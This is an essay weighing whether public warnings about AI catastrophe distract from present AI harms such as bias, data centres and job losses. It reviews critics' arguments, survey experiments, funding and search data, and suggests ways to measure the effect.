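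The word "distraction" implies that the attention should have stayed where it was. A nurse who leaves a sprained ankle to treat a heart attack takes attention from the ankle, but few people would call the heart attack a distraction. Whether moving attention to AI catastrophe is a mistake depends on how likely the catastrophe is and how bad each harm would be, and people already disagree about both. Whether concern about catastrophe reduces attention to present harms is easier to investigate.

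Suppose a legislature spends 100 hours a year on AI, including 10 on catastrophe. Then some famous scientists warn of extinction, and the legislature responds in one of two ways:

| | Before the warning | Most new hours come from other subjects | Most new hours come from present harms |
|---|---|---|---|
| All AI subjects | 100 | 160 | 120 |
| Catastrophe | 10 | 60 | 60 |
| Present harms | 90 | 100 | 60 |

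Present harms get a smaller share of the time in both cases, but the hours spent on them rise by 10 in the first and fall by 30 in the second. A critic who looks only at shares will conclude that concern about catastrophe drew attention from present harms in both cases.

### The complaint in autumn 2026

In September 2026 Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, urged a slowdown in AI development because of the danger to humanity. Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, called such warnings "a highly convenient way to not address the already known harms". In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (2026), the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus complained that a constant focus on the end of the world had made things worse.

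Timnit Gebru, one of the four authors who answered the 2023 pause letter, returned to the subject that autumn. Democracy Now!'s *The Real Existential Risk Is AI CEOs Avoiding Oversight* (2026) reports her view that executives market "faulty, unreliable systems" as superintelligent and lobby to regulate themselves, to avoid liability under existing laws. In November, Ethan Mollick of the Wharton business school told Mills (2026), in *AI doomsday hype is "stealing all the attention" from immediate threats*, that he had a thousand other worries about AI.

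Their lists of present dangers differ from the one in the 2023 reply, which PC Gamer quoted:

| | Dangers named |
|---|---|
| Gebru and her co-authors, March 2023 | Exploited workers, data theft, synthetic media, concentrated power |
| Lennard, September 2026 | Data centres, AI in classrooms, AI in war |
| Gebru, October and November 2026 | Unreliable systems, companies that escape liability, environmental damage from data centres |
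| Mollick, November 2026 | Automation of jobs, damage to schools |

The differences affect what would count as evidence. A finding that warnings of extinction reduced newspaper coverage of synthetic media would be weak evidence on whether they helped companies build data centres. Some of Mollick's worries are also forecasts, since he expects AI to affect jobs and wants a policy ready. He agrees that we should worry about an apocalypse too, and objects only to how much of the conversation it takes up.

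Gebru is more suspicious of motives. In the podcast episode *The real danger of AI (w/ Timnit Gebru)* (Duran 2026), she says that OpenAI and Anthropic were intensifying their talk of doom ahead of selling shares to the public and seeking defence contracts, and that they now use that talk as an excuse not to sell shares. This could be true, but it is hard to test because the same explanation fits both a decision to sell shares and a decision not to.

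Lennard sets motives aside, which is sensible, because a sincere warning can distract people as easily as a cynical one. She also notes that the executives spoke up just as opposition to data centres and classroom AI was growing across the political spectrum. That opposition grew after more than three years of prominent warnings about extinction, so the warnings can't have distracted people very effectively from those two problems, even if the timing may look suspicious.

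### Swoboda and colleagues' reconstruction

Swoboda and colleagues turn the complaint, as critics make it in the press, into a formal argument:

1. Talk of existential risk from AI has four effects:
   - (a) It increases hype and investment.
   - (b) Technology executives dominate public discussion of AI policy while calling for self-regulation.
   - (c) AI companies steer public discussion towards future risks.
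   - (d) Political leaders focus their legislation on future AI.
2. If it has these effects, it distracts from the real harms AI causes today.
3. So it distracts from those harms.

On (a), they accept that investment has soared. Funding for generative AI grew nearly eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion. But they think the release of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation, because it attracted investors and made people worry about where the technology was going. More investment could also pay for work on present harms.

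In response to the claim that warnings of extinction help AI executives gain influence, Swoboda and colleagues point out that academics, politicians and philanthropists also signed the 2023 statement on extinction. Executives in other industries have had plenty of influence without predicting disaster, and tobacco and energy companies used theirs to play risks down. Swoboda and colleagues also argue that warnings of extinction strengthen the case for regulating AI now.

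A more recent event gives (b) some support. *The Real Existential Risk Is AI Company CEOs* (Goodman, 2026) reports that President Trump and leading AI executives signed a set of voluntary safety standards at the White House on 29 September 2026. Voluntary standards are close to the self-regulation that Gebru describes. But the executives run some of the world's richest companies, and they might well have received the same invitation and lenient terms if none of them had ever mentioned extinction.

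Swoboda and colleagues find little evidence for (c). They mention that Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, called biased pictures from the company's image generator "unacceptable", and that Google withdrew the feature. This is weak evidence against (c), since a company can apologise for an embarrassing product and still prefer to discuss the distant future with regulators. Swoboda and colleagues concede that a company could distract people somewhat by talking abstractly about systems that don't exist and playing down current harms. They think this would be risky, because frightened voters tend to want more regulation.

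Their evidence against (d) comes mainly from 2023 and 2024. President Biden's executive order on AI dealt with bias, fraud and job losses. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed bills on deepfakes and vetoed one about catastrophic risks from the largest models. The veto is now out of date as evidence, because a year later California enacted SB 53, which covers such risks, though the state also passed many other AI laws.

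They reject premise 2 because attention and resources aren't always fixed, and a person who starts to worry about extinction may notice other dangers too. But they allow that there could be "some" distraction. For example, a developer worried about present harms might pay to remove biased and toxic material from its training data, while one worried about extinction might consider that a waste of money.

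Swoboda and his co-authors conclude that the distraction claim is largely unsupported. That seems a fair judgment of the evidence its supporters have offered, but it doesn't show that the claim is false. Their reconstruction also has critics defending more than they need to, since someone could give up (a), (c) and (d) and argue only that executives have too much influence over policy. One of the co-authors, Risto Uuk, works for the Future of Life Institute, which published the pause letter, so he has an interest in the answer, as Gebru does.

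### Three experiments on public concern

The best evidence about ordinary people comes from *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025). Hoes and Gilardi ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people in total, 1,500 in Britain and the rest in the United States. They divided participants into four groups. Three groups each read five headlines with short introductions. One group read about AI as a threat to humanity, another about its immediate harms and another about its benefits. The fourth group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in style wouldn't affect the results.

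The participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various harms, how likely the harms were within ten years, and how big their impact would be. These are the main effects of reading about existential threats, with a star for those that remained statistically significant after a correction for the number of tests:

| Rating | First study | Second study | Third study |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1 to 5) | +0.28* | – | +0.25* |
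| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1 to 5) | +0.18* | – | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm (1 to 10) | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harm (1 to 10) | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

The headlines made people more worried about catastrophe but, on most measures, did not make them less worried about immediate harms. People in all groups thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and that the immediate harms were more likely.

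The exception is the fall of 0.42 in the second study, which is what the distraction claim predicts. Its adjusted p-value was 0.051, just above the usual significance threshold of 0.05. The third study was larger and found a small rise. Its uncertainty is roughly 0.3 points either way on the ten-point scale, so a true fall of more than about 0.2 points is unlikely, which is good evidence against a large distraction effect.

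Some people have read too much into the result. A 2025 blog post, *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, concludes from it that the distraction claim is simply untrue. Hoes was more careful in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, saying that discussion of long-term risks is "not automatically" at the expense of present problems.

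One reason to interpret these results cautiously is that participants didn't have to choose between concerns. They could rate both discrimination and extinction at 9 out of 10, whereas an editor with one space on the front page has to pick one story. Reading about extinction also didn't cause participants to miss other news. In a real newspaper, a story about extinction may replace one about a wrongful arrest, so readers never learn of the arrest and can't worry about it. The experiments also measured the effect of a few headlines on one occasion, while the critics object to years of coverage.

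A 2026 review, *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, similarly treats the experiments as evidence against a simple effect on individuals. It considers the effects on institutions' agendas, funding and regulation an open question.

### Policies, searches and grants

A review from late 2023, on which Swoboda and colleagues rely, looked for effects of concern about catastrophe beyond those on individual opinion. It considered five kinds of evidence. Its author, who works in AI governance and is closer to the AI safety side, warned that none of them was conclusive by itself.

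The first was policy, where Biden's executive order suggested that officials could address catastrophe and discrimination together. The second was Google searches. Interest in prominent AI ethics researchers and organisations was mostly at least as high after the warnings of spring 2023 as before. A statistical model of the search data found few clear effects. Greater interest in existential risk was associated with less interest in copyright but more interest in the Algorithmic Justice League, which Joy Buolamwini founded. The author admitted that other causes could easily explain these patterns. The third was social media, where AI ethics advocates gained followers at least as fast as before.

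The fourth was funding, and here the figures are easier to interpret. The Ford Foundation's grants to two AI ethics organisations, converted to yearly amounts, look like this:

| | Grant made in 2021 | Grant made in August 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic Justice League | $114,000 a year | $443,000 a year |
| DAIR | $333,000 a year | $550,000 a year |

These organisations didn't lose money when extinction became a popular subject. But their grants might have been even larger without the competition, and a foundation can take many months to change its priorities.

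The last argument was a comparison with environmentalism. Air pollution contributes to about a tenth of deaths worldwide, but climate change gets far more attention at international summits. It isn't obvious that this attention has set back work on air pollution. Rich countries began to reduce air pollution before they took much interest in the climate, and burning fuel is a cause of both problems. Biased hiring software and uncontrollable AI may have less in common, which would weaken the comparison.

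### Which warnings move people

A test of campaign messages suggests that extinction competes poorly with other concerns about AI for public attention. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,063 Americans in October 2025. They wrote three messages on each of six themes: jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. Each respondent saw 15 sets of four messages and picked the most and least compelling in each set. This method forces people to choose between messages, unlike the ratings in Hoes and Gilardi's experiments.

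Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children. Messages about existential risk came last overall and did poorly in every age group, though they ranked fourth among people aged 18 to 24. Trippenbach and colleagues also report that searches for "AI regulation" were close to zero until August 2025, when news of suicides linked to chatbots seemed to produce a rise.

If extinction messages interest people so little, they probably don't take much public attention from anything else. But inequality, the theme closest to the usual concerns of AI ethics, was also among the weaker themes. Campaigners against discrimination may therefore lose more public attention to stories about jobs and children than to stories about extinction. In an earlier survey of five countries, AI as a whole ranked below war, climate change and unemployment, so the two communities may be competing for a small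 share of public concern.

Trippenbach and colleagues are campaigners who want the public to demand protection from AI's dangers, including extinction, and they recommend talking about jobs and children to achieve this. Their test measured which messages people find compelling when compared side by side, not how many petitions anyone would sign. It took place almost a year before the warnings of September 2026.

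### Competition for particular resources

Legislators, funders and editors have to divide limited time, money or space among issues, while survey respondents don't. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* reports that a House of Lords committee said apocalyptic concerns must not distract policymakers from more immediate problems. The warning makes sense for a committee with a fixed number of meetings, but it doesn't show that such distraction happens.

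Catastrophic risks and present harms compete most clearly for attention when an agenda has a fixed number of places. At Britain's AI Safety Summit in November 2023, three of the four roundtables about risks covered subjects related to existential risk. The fourth had to cover democracy, human rights and fairness together. The organisers said other international bodies and national governments were better placed to deal with present harms. That division of labour is reasonable if those bodies and governments do deal with them.

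Discrimination later lost priority in Europe's code of practice and at Britain's renamed AI Security Institute, while more dramatic dangers kept it. Both decisions are consistent with the distraction claim but do not confirm it, since the code's drafters and the British government had other reasons, and talk of extinction may not have been the cause.

Money is even harder to trace. Jecker, Atuire and colleagues (2024) note in *AI and the falling sky* that the philosopher William MacAskill, a leading longtermist, accepts that his view favours moving resources away from present problems such as global poverty. That trade-off is real, but the money may not come from AI ethics. A donor who became convinced that AI will never threaten humanity might fund malaria nets rather than a group working on present AI harms, such as the Algorithmic Justice League.

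Jecker and colleagues argue that companies that profit from AI have a conflict of interest when they lead public debate about its ethics. This is true even if their executives are honest, because people tend to overlook problems that would be expensive for them to fix. A company may find it cheaper to promise careful tests of its next model than to compensate people harmed by its current one. If officials mostly listen to such companies, they may hear a lot about testing future models and little about compensating people already harmed.

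The experiments and the reconstruction don't refute this version of the distraction claim, because it can be true even if the public hasn't forgotten about bias. It is also compatible with taking catastrophe seriously. Jecker and colleagues want existential risk to be considered alongside other urgent concerns, and an AI safety researcher could agree that companies shouldn't choose which dangers governments discuss.

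### The mirror-image complaint

People who worry about extinction can make the opposite complaint, that attention to present harms draws attention from catastrophe. Yudkowsky, for example, suspects that researchers on bias are broadening the meaning of "AI safety" to stop work on extinction. The argument doesn't simply divide left from right. On the day Lennard's article appeared, Futrelle (2026), in *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers*, told readers of another left-wing American magazine to be afraid and called for aggressive regulation.

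Some of the evidence against the distraction claim also supports the opposite complaint, that concern about present harms draws attention from catastrophe. In 2024 Newsom signed bills on deepfakes, which shows that a governor could act on present harms despite the talk of catastrophe. But he vetoed the bill on catastrophe, partly because it overlooked smaller, specialised models. A safety researcher could say that attention to ordinary AI had delayed the world's protection by a year. However, Newsom also said that the bill could burden California's companies, and that objection would have applied even if nobody had mentioned smaller models.

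Concern about catastrophe can draw attention from present harms, and the reverse can happen at another time or in another institution. If an office has five inspectors, each one assigned to dangerous models is unavailable to check hiring software, and vice versa. This limit on staff is not a reason to put either job first.

### What data would decide it

Researchers would need to look at how institutions divide limited time and money, and estimate how they would have divided it without the warnings. Newspapers are a good place to start because their past coverage is easy to count. Suppose newspapers that gave heavy coverage to the warnings of September 2026 went from 20 stories a month about present harms to 14, while similar newspapers that largely ignored the warnings went from 20 to 19. The estimated effect would be

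(14 − 20) − (19 − 20) = −5 stories a month.

The comparison would be misleading if the first group of newspapers was already publishing fewer stories about present harms, so the researchers should check the trend over several earlier months. They should also count stories on all other subjects, to see whether coverage of extinction replaced coverage of present harms, such as wrongful arrests, or of unrelated subjects, such as football.

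An experiment might be able to test whether concern about catastrophe distracts legislators from present harms. Researchers could randomly assign legislative staff to a briefing on AI catastrophe or one on an unrelated subject, then ask them all to plan twenty committee hearings. The staff would need to be free to choose any topic. If they could choose only between hearings on AI catastrophe and hearings on AI's present harms, any increase in the first would reduce the second, even if no such trade-off exists in real legislatures.

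Foundations that have funded work on catastrophe could disclose which applications they narrowly rejected at the time. Those applications would show whether the money would otherwise have gone mostly to AI ethics, such as work on biased software, or to unrelated causes, such as malaria.

To study corporate influence, researchers could compare what AI companies say about extinction in public with what they ask for in private meetings and lobbying documents, then follow particular clauses through successive drafts of a law. The critics would have a strong case if a company warned of catastrophe while lobbying against liability for present harms, and legislators cited the warning as their reason for dropping a liability clause. If the legislators had already decided to drop the clause because of its cost, the warning did not affect that law, whatever the company intended.
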